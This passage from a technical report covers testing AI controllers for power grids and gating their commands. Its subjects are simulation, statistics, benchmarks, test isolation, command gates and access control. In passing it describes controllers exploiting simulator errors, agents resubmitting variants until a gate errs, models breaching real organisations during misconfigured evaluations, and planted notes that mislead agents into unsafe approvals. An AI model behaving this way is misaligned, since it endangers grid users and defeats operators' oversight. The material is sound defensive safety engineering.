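In historical replay, testers feed the system recorded measurements from past days and log what it would have done. The data are real, so they include gaps, delays and mislabelled devices. Replay quickly shows whether the system crashes on a missing value, responds late when 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour, or proposes an absurd action.

Replaying past data is close to a complete test of a forecasting model, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Testers can compare each forecast with what happened, as long as the supplier didn't train the model on the same days.

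Replaying recorded grid data is a limited test of an AI controller, because the recording shows only how the grid responded to the operators. If the operators raised a power station's output at 17:05 and the AI would have disconnected a power line instead, the measurements from 17:10 onwards don't show what would have happened with the AI in charge. Testers can therefore judge each of the AI's decisions separately, but not a sequence of them. Recordings also contain few disasters, because operators usually prevented them. Ten years of data at one decision every five minutes gives about a million decisions, but perhaps only a handful of severe storms.

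### Simulation and the digital twin

A simulator calculates how the grid responds to each command, so testers can follow a chain of decisions to its end. Steady-state simulation gives the power flows and voltages after the grid has settled. Dynamic simulation covers the seconds after a disturbance, when generators can fall out of step with each other or the voltage can collapse. A system that switches lines needs both kinds of test, because steady-state simulation can show a safe settled state that the grid would never reach.

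The simulator's simplifications limit which problems the tests can reveal. Many fast studies use an approximation called DC power flow, which estimates the flow on each line but assumes that voltages are normal. Even millions of scenarios run this way would not reveal excessive voltage like that in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

Dynamic simulations are easy to misread. *AgentiGrid* (2026) points out in a review of AI agents for grid studies that a completed simulation does not establish that the grid is stable. The results must also be checked against stability criteria, which almost none of the reviewed agents did. A simulation may fail because of a real instability, a numerical problem, a wrong parameter or a bad starting point, according to *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). Testers who blame the AI for every failed run will reject good systems, but discarding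 the failed runs may hide blackouts.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning should be tested on a different simulator from the one it trained on. During training, it may have learned to exploit an error in the simulator, such as a battery model that gives back slightly more energy than it took in. Exploiting that error would also raise its score in a test on the same simulator.

A digital twin adds the current state of the particular network, including which breakers are open and which lines are out for repair. It can show that a command would be dangerous this week even though it is safe on the planned network. However, like a command gate, the twin can make the same mistakes as the AI if both rely on the same outdated records.

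Testers can keep two models of the grid. One represents the true grid and stays hidden from the AI. The other represents the grid as it appears in the control room, with errors the testers add deliberately. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses a hidden true grid of this kind to test safety checks for AI agents.

Engineers also have to validate the simulator by checking that it reproduces recorded disturbances they did not use to tune it. If the frequency fell to 49.6 Hz in a real event and the simulator gives 49.8 Hz, the simulator understates the drop, and the AI will look safer than it is. A good match is evidence that the simulator is accurate only for the kinds of event on record.

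### Real control hardware on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the AI sends its commands to real control computers and relays, while a simulator supplies the voltages and currents that these devices would measure. PowerCyber, a test bed of this type, combines a Siemens SCADA system, physical relays and synchronised measuring devices with a real-time simulation of the grid, according to *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025).

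This stage finds faults in the connections between the AI and the equipment. For example, the AI might send "20" to mean 20 MW, while the controller reads it as 20% of a power station's output. If a confirmation gets lost, the AI might repeat a command the device has already carried out. A relay might trip because two permitted commands arrived a tenth of a second apart. A pure simulation would miss these faults unless its designers had thought of them.

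The hardware runs in real time, so one test bench can test only 105,120 five-minute decisions a year. A bench also represents only a small part of a grid. The size of PowerCyber, for example, is limited by its simulator's capacity and the number of physical devices. Hardware tests are good for finding integration faults, but they can't provide the number of trials needed for the statistics.

### Choosing the scenarios

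The table gives examples of what tests of the redispatch system should include. The examples use the operating envelope from the specification (demand of 8 to 22 GW, at most two major lines out, and fresh measurements from 95% of substations).

| Type of scenario | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | A mild weekday with slow changes in demand | Few commands, all within operating limits |
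| Contingency | A line trips just after the AI has shifted power onto it | The grid stays within its limits and can soon withstand another failure |
| Extreme weather | Demand reaches 21 GW while ice shuts down wind farms | The AI relieves overloads at least as well as the existing dispatch program |
| Bad measurements | A meter repeats its last value for an hour | The AI sends no unsafe command because of that meter |
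| Outside the envelope | A third major line goes out of service | Commands stop within one cycle |
| Hostile input | A forged measurement, or a note in an outage request that tells an AI agent to open a breaker | No unsafe command, and an alert to the operators |

Testing the controller on normal days is worthwhile because it reveals needless adjustments. A controller that adjusts 30 power stations every five minutes to save a few dollars wears out equipment and makes the operators' screens harder to follow.

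Testers should run many scenarios just inside and just outside the limits of the operating envelope, for example at 21.9 and 22.1 GW, or with 96% and 94% of substations reporting. Al-Refai and colleagues also call for evidence that the system detects when it has left its envelope and that local errors do not grow into system-wide failures. Tests should include weather more extreme than any on record, because records are eventually broken.

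Tests also need to combine faults, because a storm can bring down a line, cut the communication link used to report it, and raise demand within the same ten minutes. They also need to vary when faults occur. If the AI needs three switching steps to reroute power, a line should sometimes fail after the second.

To check how an AI handles bad measurements, testers can use a second program to disturb its inputs, then measure how much its performance drops. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) does this for a learned controller on a 14-node test network and maps the areas where disturbances do the most harm. A grid operator could use such a map to decide where to install a second meter.

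### How many trials are enough?

The reasoning behind the 34-year trial for IEC 61508 also applies to individual decisions. If each decision has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of seeing no unsafe decisions in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If testers see none in n trials, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

The redispatch system makes 105,120 decisions a year, or 1,051,200 in ten years. To show that it produces fewer than one unsafe command in ten years, testers need three times that many trials, about 3.15 million, without a failure. This would take 30 years on a live grid. If one trial fails, testers need about 5 million in total. If engineers then retrain the model to remove the fault, testers must start counting again because the earlier trials tested a different model.

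Two NASA researchers made the general case against relying on such tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy in real time would take more than a million years. But they allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The expected test time before the first failure is roughly

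D = R · K · t / P

Here R is the time to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission in hours, and P the allowed probability of failure during the mission. A flight controller may receive 10 inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. The redispatch system receives 12 an hour, so it needs only 1/3,000 as many trials to cover the same period. If a simulated trial takes 10 seconds, one computer can run 3.15 million trials in a year, and 100 computers can run that many in four days.

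So the number of trials is manageable in simulation, but the 10 seconds may be optimistic. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also check whether each answer was right. For redispatch, that means checking every command against every credible contingency.

The purchase specification in the previous section sets an easier target of 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000 for each of four conditions, because it relies on the command gate to stop most unsafe proposals. Meeting this target takes 30,000 trials per condition without an unsafe proposal, or 120,000 in total, which one computer could finish in two weeks. The gate therefore needs its own tests, including some together with the AI, because Butler and Finelli find that engineers cannot safely assume that even separately written programs fail independently.

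Trials also have to be independent, which is harder to achieve than running many of them. At one proposal every five minutes, 30,000 storm proposals cover about 104 days of storms. If the system misjudges a certain kind of storm, it will probably be wrong all day, so that day's 288 proposals are closer to one trial than to 288. If each day counts as one trial, 104 different storm days without a failure show only that the system fails on fewer than about 3% of such days. Replaying ten old storms with small random changes would give even weaker evidence. Testers should report how many different storms they used as well as how many proposals they checked.

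Nobody can wait 30 years for evidence from the real grid, so most of it has to come from simulation, which is only as reliable as the simulator. Suppose the simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome in one real situation out of 10,000. Three million clean trials would then not support a claim of one failure in a million on the real grid, because the simulator would count those failures as safe. Beyond a certain point, a grid operator learns more by comparing the simulator with another real disturbance than by running another million scenarios.

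Testing alone therefore can't justify letting an AI system command a grid. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard takes a similar view of conventional software, recommending probabilistic testing but recognising that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. The rest of the evidence has to come from restrictions on what the system can do and from equipment that limits the damage from its mistakes.

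### Sampling rare events more often

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than in life, and then correcting for this. The method is called importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is its probability in the test:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failed trials) / n

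The earlier system is wrong once in 100 times during storms, which fill 1% of the year, and never otherwise. In 20,000 ordinary random trials, testers would see about 200 storm proposals and only two failures. If they make half the trials storms, they will see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is the right answer, and it rests on 100 failures instead of two, which also gives engineers more examples to study.

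The estimate depends on knowing how common storms are. If climate change has raised their share of the year to 2%, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. Importance sampling can also make a fault easier to miss if it appears in conditions the testers did not expect to be dangerous. For example, it could run fewer tests than ordinary random sampling on quiet spring afternoons, when solar output is high and demand is low.

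Another method, splitting, divides the path to a disaster into stages. Testers might run several thousand simulations to find how often a first line overloads, start several thousand more from the overloaded states to find how often a second line trips, and so on. If each of three stages has a probability of 1 in 100, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in a million, and testers can estimate it with far fewer than a million simulations. Splitting works well for cascading failures, which develop step by step. It is less useful for a learned model that gives a bad answer to one odd combination of inputs, because there are no intermediate stages to start from.

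Testers can also use a search program that looks for the worst scenario it can find, but the results can depend heavily on the search method. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on a 39-node test network, which has 1,035 ways of losing two of its 46 lines and transformers at once. Each method may check only 80 of them. Random choice found 8% of the 20 worst cases on average. Starting with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, including the very worst case. Starting with the lines whose ends had the most connections found none of the 20, so a plausible method can do worse than chance. This kind of search doesn't give a failure rate, because it ignores how likely each case is.

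### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-known public tests of learned grid controllers were the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE organised with partners between 2019 and 2023. Participants wrote programs that kept a simulated grid running by rerouting power and, in later editions, changing the output of power stations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the simulated grid grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020.

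*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the late 2020 edition of the challenge, in which more than 300 people took part. Each program had to get through 24 separate weeks, two from each month of the year, making a decision every five minutes. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied and was not given to the programs in advance. A run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. A program scored 0 if it did only as well as taking no action, and at least 80 if it completed the week.

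A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. In the first track, there were 9 weeks out of 24 that no program completed, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the second, there were seven such weeks, all with high shares of renewables. These were research programs taking a hard test, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. But the programs failed under heavy load and when the energy mix was at or slightly beyond the edge of what they had trained on, conditions in which operators would most want help.

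One team in the competitions did well on the scenarios used for feedback, then lost 10 points on similar hidden ones because it had fitted its program too closely to the first set. This is why the specification calls for scenarios the supplier has not seen, and the grid operator should replace them after each round of retraining. The simulated opponent also has to be unpredictable. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the organisers changed the opponent's attacks from exactly one a day to random times averaging about one a day, so that programs could not learn the schedule.

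A simple program that used no machine learning came second in the renewables track. It tried 200 suitable switching actions in a simulator and chose from them. The ten best programs in each track all simulated their actions before taking them. A buyer should ask for a comparison with a simple program of this kind, because a good score may come more from the simulator than from the AI.

A program based on AlphaZero, a method developed for board games, won the competition in 2022, and the 2023 winners combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules. Researchers still use the competition's software. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style controller on the 14-node network from 2019. In simulated 28-day runs, it kept the grid running 98.43% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. They describe this as effectively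 solving the benchmark.

A result of 98.43% would be terrible for a real grid. If failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of runs failed, or one in 32. With 28-day runs, that is a blackout about every two and a half years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test grid, which survives only three days without help, is far more strained than a real one. But the percentage is also the average of the best results from four training runs, so it probably overstates the controller's performance.

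The score leaves out much of what control room operators need to know. Zetto and colleagues got their best result by rewarding the controller for every step at which the grid was still operating. A controller could earn this reward all month while leaving the grid one fault away from a blackout, a condition the N-1 rule forbids. In the 2020 competition, programs received the complete state of the network at every step, whereas real operators have missing and wrong measurements. Marot and colleagues expected the research to lead to assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system.

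*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that lets AI agents run RTE's grid simulator for engineers. Picault and Goubet plan to test the simulation tools without any AI first, then the agents on complete studies, and finally how useful the results are to RTE's staff. This order is good because a fault in a tool can otherwise look like a fault in the agent. Early trials included networks as large as RTE's real one, but they had not yet taken systematic measurements.

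### PowerAgentBench

PowerAgentBench, published in June 2026, tests AI agents built on language models. It has one part for steady-state studies and another for dynamic studies.

The steady-state part uses the 1,035 double failures described above. An agent may check 80 of them and must then report the 20 worst. A hidden program recalculates the results and gives credit only for cases the agent has both checked and reported. Mylonas and colleagues call it a false-safe conclusion when an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a supporting calculation. The table shows how some of the methods performed on eight versions of the network.

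| Method | Share of the 20 worst cases checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Most heavily loaded lines first (no AI) | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best language model did worse than a one-line rule. Its results also varied widely between the eight versions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Command-R scored low because it submitted a report in only one of the eight versions, although it had checked 13% of the worst cases. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the output of power stations, although the tools allowed it. Newer models may well do better.

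A perfect score on this test would still be limited evidence. Mylonas and colleagues used the DC approximation, so the test cannot detect voltage problems. They say it does not replace a full security analysis. The limit of 80 checks is also artificial for such a small network, but nobody can check every combination on a large one, so the ability to choose what to check matters.

The dynamic part has two tasks. In the first, the agent must repair a solar farm's computer model, which fails all eight quality tests. It may change only four control settings and has five attempts. Two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in all ten runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

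In the second task, the agent ranks ten short circuits by severity, simulates the three worst and tests possible remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine each, and Haiku 4.5 completed seven. A small open-weight Qwen model completed none. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from errors in operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the short circuits.

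These results are much better, but ten runs are very few. The 3/n rule is too rough for such a small number. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so an agent that succeeds in all ten runs could still fail about 26% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report median times of about six to twelve minutes for the second task, which is longer than a five-minute dispatch cycle. For one of the short circuits, the agents put the lowest voltage at between 68% and 72% of nominal when the true figure was 66%, a small error but a dangerous one because it understates the voltage drop.

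Both tasks concern the work of engineers who study a grid, and neither shows whether an agent can safely operate one. Zhang and colleagues say their tasks simplify many problems of real studies, such as the details of protection equipment. In *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how well agents retrieve and analyse power-system data, leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to analyse several, often after finding the right data. Operating a grid nearly always involves several devices.

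Another drawback of public test networks is that language models may have read about the standard 39-node network, along with published solutions, during training. A grid operator can use these benchmarks to reject weak products early, but it needs to test a product on a simulation of its own network before accepting it. Those tests won't show how several operators' AI systems would react to each other unless the simulation includes neighbouring operators.

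### Isolating the test environment

The test environment has to be separate from every real system. In realistic tests, an order to open a simulated breaker looks exactly like an order to open a real one, so a wrong network address could send it to real equipment. The environment also holds detailed models of the grid, which would be valuable to an attacker. An AI agent adds a further risk because it can try routes to real systems that its testers did not plan for.

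In 2026, AI models breached real organisations during cyber security tests unrelated to power grids. OpenAI reported that its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

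Grid tests need a separate network with no physical connection to the control room or the internet. This network should contain no working passwords for real equipment, and its simulated devices should have addresses that don't exist on the live network. Staff can bring data in and take results out on storage devices that they inspect each time. Firewalls and virtual machines are useful inside the test network, but a wrong setting can break the isolation they provide. The PowerCyber testbed relies on such measures, and its evaluation gives it three points out of five for isolation.

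Keeping tests isolated is much easier when the model runs on the grid operator's own computers. A hosted model needs an outside connection, so testers should put that connection on a separate machine that can only exchange messages with the model, and use an artificial network instead of the real one. Tests with real network data or control hardware should wait until the grid operator has a local copy of the model.

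Before the AI is loaded, a separate team should try to reach the internet and the live control system from inside the test environment, and should try again after every change of equipment or settings. During the tests, somebody has to watch the network traffic and be able to cut the power. Any attempt by the AI to connect to an outside system should count as a failed test, even if the isolation blocks it.

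## Checking every command before it reaches the grid

An AI system that has passed every test can still propose an unsafe command, so the grid operator needs a way to stop that command before a breaker or power station carries it out. In the usual design, a separate program called the command gate decides whether to release each command the AI proposes. Engineers can make the gate much smaller than the AI and build it without learned models, which gives them a better chance of proving that it works as intended.

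A gate's protection depends mainly on whether it has accurate information about the grid and whether every command has to pass through it.

### Simplex architectures and safety shields

Engineers divided control in this way long before language models existed. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the equipment. A monitor watches for danger and, when necessary, hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. *S3A* (2012) explains that if the monitor and the simple controller are correct, the whole system is safe even though nobody has verified the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes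 how the burden of proof moves to the monitor, the switching logic and the simple controller.

Safety shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that depends only on the learning program's inputs and outputs, so engineers don't need to understand the neural network to restrain it. In the paper's experiments, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that the shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. On a grid, this means a model of the power network, and errors in that model are the main weakness of command gates.

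Some shields replace an unsafe command instead of blocking it. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed action and compares the predicted load on every line with its limit. If a line would exceed its limit, the shield searches a short, prepared list for the safe action that changes the fewest control settings from the proposal. Counting settings can mislead, because opening one line counts as one change but may redirect hundreds of megawatts, while adjusting five power stations by 1 MW each counts as five and does very little. The list may also contain no safe action. A shield that chooses substitutes issues commands itself, so the grid operator would have to test it as a controller. A gate that can only release or block commands is easier to verify, but it needs a fallback that can take over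 when it keeps blocking.

### One command, step by step

Suppose that at 17:05 the redispatch system proposes raising one power station's output by 20 MW and lowering another's by the same amount to relieve a heavily loaded line. The numbers are illustrative.

The AI submits its proposal as a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the kind of action, the equipment and the amount. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that accepts only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, shedding a limited amount of load, and doing nothing. The gate rejects a request if the power station is unknown or the amount is over the limit, such as 200 MW where the limit is 20 MW. It should also check that the grid is within the operating envelope. These checks are quick, but a dangerous request can still pass them all.

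The gate then takes a snapshot of the grid's current state and uses the digital twin to calculate the flows and voltages the command would produce. To apply the N-1 rule, it repeats the calculation for every credible contingency. Checking 10,000 contingencies at 10 milliseconds each would take 100 seconds on one processor, or two seconds on 50.

The gate then compares the command's predicted effect with the operating limits. Suppose the busiest line would carry 93% of its rating after the command, but 104% if the line beside it failed. The command would break the N-1 rule, so the gate blocks it.

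When Rafy's gate blocks a command, it takes no action, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the command to an operator or a separately certified controller. A grid operator could have the gate reject a command outright if it calculates a breach, but hold the command until an operator has looked at it if the gate can't reach a result, perhaps because measurements are missing.

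The grid operator should also limit how often the AI may revise a rejected command. If the gate wrongly passes 1 unsafe command in 100 and the AI submits 50 unsafe variants of the same idea, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, assuming the gate's errors are independent. An AI that keeps trying will tend to find the gate's mistakes even if nobody designed it to.

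Finally, the gate records its decision. In Rafy's design, each log entry includes a hash calculated partly from the previous entry's hash, so altering an old record changes the hashes that follow. Investigators can detect the alteration by comparing the log with a trusted copy of a later hash.

### What happens when the gate's model is wrong

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated 14-node network with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A random program stood in for the AI agent. In 500 simulated attack trials, Rafy set the program to propose an unsafe command 84% of the time, which produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format check stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious text stopped half. The gate stopped all 421 and let through every safe command.

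This result shows only that the program follows its own rules, as Rafy acknowledges. The test used the same network model to label commands as unsafe and to check them, so the gate's results were almost bound to match the labels.

The more informative test gave the gate a wrong model. The table shows the share of unsafe commands it then accepted.

| Size of the error | Real demand differs from measured demand by up to this much | Real line ratings are lower than modelled by this much |
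|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The rating errors were more dangerous because they all overstated how much power the lines could carry. If the model rates a line at 1,000 MW but the line can carry only 800 MW, a command that puts 900 MW on it looks safe but overloads it by 12.5%. This could easily happen on a real grid, because a gate that takes its ratings from a weather forecast may use ratings that are too high when the wind drops.

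A grid operator can protect against this by setting the gate's limits at 80% of each modelled rating. That would have covered the largest rating error in Rafy's test, but it would leave a fifth of the modelled capacity unused on days when the ratings were right. Rafy calls this choice a matter of operating policy. The experiment used the DC approximation and invented line ratings, and it did not check contingencies, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a real network. But they show that a grid operator needs to know how accurate its ratings are before relying on a gate.

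### A gate that checks permission

A command can also be wrong because nobody authorised it, whatever its physical effects. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a program that stands between a language model and a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. It enforces four rules:

- The model can use only the tools on an approved list.
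- It must finish within a set number of steps.
- It can take no action with side effects until an operator approves.
- Any figures in its answers must come from conventional programs or from the request itself.

Four language models each attempted 118 tasks three times, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some of the tasks included hostile instructions, corrupted measurements or failed services. The rules held in every run to which they applied, whichever model was used. The models completed between 90% and 94% of the tasks. The researchers also tested one model without the enforcement layer, and it carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that required approval. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the language model itself.

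The total of 1,416 makes the evidence for some rules look stronger than it is. The approval rule applied to only 180 runs. With no failures in 180 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. These runs were not fully independent, because many repeated the same task. The restricted actions were also harmless, since they only simulated the loss of a line or started one of two kinds of forecast. No run switched real or simulated equipment under the operator's control.

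The layer doesn't check whether a request is sensible. In three of a separate set of 60 approval runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the operator had asked for the loss of two. The layer still withheld each proposal until it received approval, as the rule required. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, the model used the wrong data source, date or other setting. One answer about forecast demand, for example, gave genuine figures from the generation forecast instead.

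A grid operator therefore needs both kinds of check. Mylonas and colleagues' system enforces who may act, and Rafy's gate tests what the action would do to the grid. Each approval from Mylonas and colleagues' system works once, covers only the exact request, and expires after 300 seconds by default. That is a full dispatch cycle, and a line could fail in that time, so a redispatch system would need a shorter limit or a second check just before release.

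### Evidence the AI did not use

A gate that shares the AI's data can approve a dangerous command because of the same error that led the AI to propose it, as in the earlier example of an outdated network map. In that case, their agreement is not evidence that the command is safe.

Xia measured this effect on a simulated 123-node feeder (a distribution line and its branches) with 26 solar power systems. The test used 1,654 requests to let some of these systems export more power, which raises the voltage. Xia placed all the requests close to the voltage limit. The conventional gate calculated the resulting voltages on a digital twin and ran standard tests for bad data. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. With falsified data, it approved 95% of unsafe requests, and the bad-data tests seldom helped.

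Xia's alternative takes readings through a separate channel from up to four customer meters, chosen where the command is expected to raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and compares the total with the limit.

Suppose the voltage must not exceed 1.05 times its nominal value. The shared estimate of the present voltage is 1.038, and the command should raise it by 0.009. The conventional gate calculates 1.047 and approves the command. But an independent meter reads 1.045. Adding the same rise gives 1.054, which is over the limit, so the command fails a check that uses the meter.

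The table compares several gates in Xia's experiment. With a 1% safety margin, a gate blocks any command predicted to bring the voltage within 1% of the limit.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with falsified data | Safe requests refused with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters, used only to look for disagreement | 58% | 4% |
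| Independent meters, used to recalculate the result | 3.1% | 22% |

Wider margins are a poor remedy, since the 1% margin refused every safe request and still approved more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Checking whether the meters disagree with the estimate also missed many unsafe requests. In the illustration they differ by only 0.007, and ordinary meter errors can hide much of that difference. The last gate does better because the independent reading overrides the estimate. When Xia instead blended the same readings into the estimate, the false data outweighed them. When both methods were tuned to refuse about the same number of safe requests, blending approved 32% of the unsafe ones, while direct recalculation approved 8%.

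The gate with the best result also refused 22% of safe requests, mostly because of meter error. In the illustration, the true voltage might be 1.040, and the command would then have produced a safe 1.049. The share refused should be lower in ordinary use, because every safe request in the experiment lay within 1% of the limit. A nearly identical gate refused 56% of the safe requests closest to the limit but only 1% of those furthest from it. Xia suggests reserving the extra check for close cases.

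The 3.1% is also a favourable figure. It comes from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate could plausibly be about 1% to 7%. When Xia adapted the simulated attacks to this gate, 20% of the unsafe requests got through, although most breached the limit only slightly. An earlier version of the gate let through 87%, because part of its calculation still depended on the data under attack. The gate's designers therefore have to trace the source of every number it uses, including the predicted effect of the command.

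Accidental errors in the records cause similar trouble. Distribution lines usually have three phases, or separate live conductors, and utilities sometimes record a customer's equipment on the wrong one. With these errors, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the gate looks up their phase in the same faulty records. The independent gate did better partly because it carried out a quarter or half of the request first. If half the command should raise the voltage by 0.0045 and the meters show a rise of 0.008, the model is wrong and the gate stops there.

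This was a simulation of one feeder. Xia notes that reading meters on demand takes minutes. The method could therefore suit the release of solar power or a slow redispatch, but not frequency control. A transmission operator would need another independent source, such as a second set of measuring devices with its own communication links.

### What shared data does to the failure rate

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the AI's proposals is unsafe and the gate misses 1 unsafe proposal in 100. If the gate's errors are independent of the AI's, 1 proposal in 100,000 is unsafe and gets through.

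Now suppose that a fifth of the unsafe proposals stem from wrong data that the gate shares, and that it misses all of these. If p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, s the part of them caused by shared data, and m the gate's miss rate for the rest, the share that gets through is

p × (s + (1 − s) × m) = 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208

This is about 2 in 10,000, or 21 times as many. For a system that makes 105,120 proposals a year, it means about 22 unsafe commands instead of one.

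Making the gate more accurate would hardly help. If it missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other unsafe proposals, the total would still be about 2 in 10,000. Halving the share caused by common data would nearly halve the total. A grid operator that can afford only one improvement should therefore probably choose independent measurements over a more detailed twin.

The purchase specification worked out earlier has the same problem. Its target was one unsafe command in ten years, but if a fifth of the unsafe proposals came from shared data, there would be about two unsafe commands a year.

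### Why the check has to be compulsory

Some AI agents check their own proposals, which raises the question of whether a compulsory gate is necessary. Xia gave three of Anthropic's models access to the independent meters without telling them to use it. The models used the meters in 89% to 100% of cases, and none of their decisions caused a violation in 174 unsafe requests with falsified data.

But a misleading note in the material the models read led two of the three to approve a total of three unsafe requests. Dai and colleagues argue more generally that prompts are not enforceable constraints. An instruction to check first is just more text, which the model may not follow.

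In a further experiment, Xia offered the gate to two models as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not measurably reduce violations. Mistakes by the gate itself caused nearly all the remaining violations. But a simple script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though the script then got nothing done. An agent that already uses the gate reliably loses little when it becomes compulsory, and a grid operator can't be sure that the agent's next version will be as reliable.

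### Closing every other path to the equipment

Rafy's safety guarantee holds only if every command passes through the gate and the equipment carries out only what the gate releases. A single forgotten connection could let commands bypass the gate. The grid operator can prevent this by controlling which passwords and network routes each part of the system has. The table shows an example for the redispatch system.

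| Who or what | Can read | Can change | Can command equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Copies of grid measurements | Its own requests to the gate | No |
| Command gate | Measurements, independent meters, network records, limits | Its own log | Only the 30 named power stations, within the agreed band |
| Control-room operators | All of these | The AI's on/off switch | Yes, through their existing system |
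| Engineers | All of these | Network records and limits, with a second person's agreement | No |
| Supplier | Fault reports | Nothing without a temporary, supervised connection | No |

This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program has only the access its task requires. The gate needs separate credentials that the AI can't read. The gate's access should also be narrow, so that an intruder who takes over the gate can adjust 30 power stations by a limited amount but can't open a breaker. The AI must not be able to use an operator's account or screen, because its commands would then look like the operator's. CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines.

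The ban on changing network records matters as much as the ban on commanding equipment. An AI agent that could raise a line's rating in the database could overload the line without bypassing the gate, because the gate would approve the command.

CISA and its partners prefer designs that push the data the AI needs out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back in. Where data have to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer, which special hardware can enforce by having a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. This suits a system that only gives advice well, since an operator reads the advice and acts on it.

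A system that issues commands has to send them into the grid's control network, so the one-way rule can't fully apply to it. The grid operator can use two separate channels. Measurements leave through a one-way link, and requests in a fixed format enter through a connection that ends at the gate and accepts nothing else. Even an attacker who completely controls the AI can only send requests to change the output of a named power station, and the gate checks each request.

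The gate should also run on its own computer. *S3A* places the monitor and the safe controller on a dedicated chip, separate from the complex controller's processor. If they all shared a machine, a crash or an intruder could disable the gate along with the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that a simplex system is safe only while the monitor and the safe controller run correctly in every control cycle. Equipment must therefore ignore the AI whenever the gate stops responding. Letting commands through when the gate stops would remove the protection during the kind of disturbance that is likely to crash a computer.

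Staff can test these checks by sending a harmless forbidden command. Mylonas and colleagues added a dummy tool to their system that was not on the approved list, and confirmed that the layer blocked it and that it ran once they switched the list off. A grid operator could do the same with a simulated breaker on the live network's command system, and repeat the test after every software update. If the forbidden command goes through, staff have found a gap in the checks before a dangerous command gets through it.

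### Sequences of safe commands

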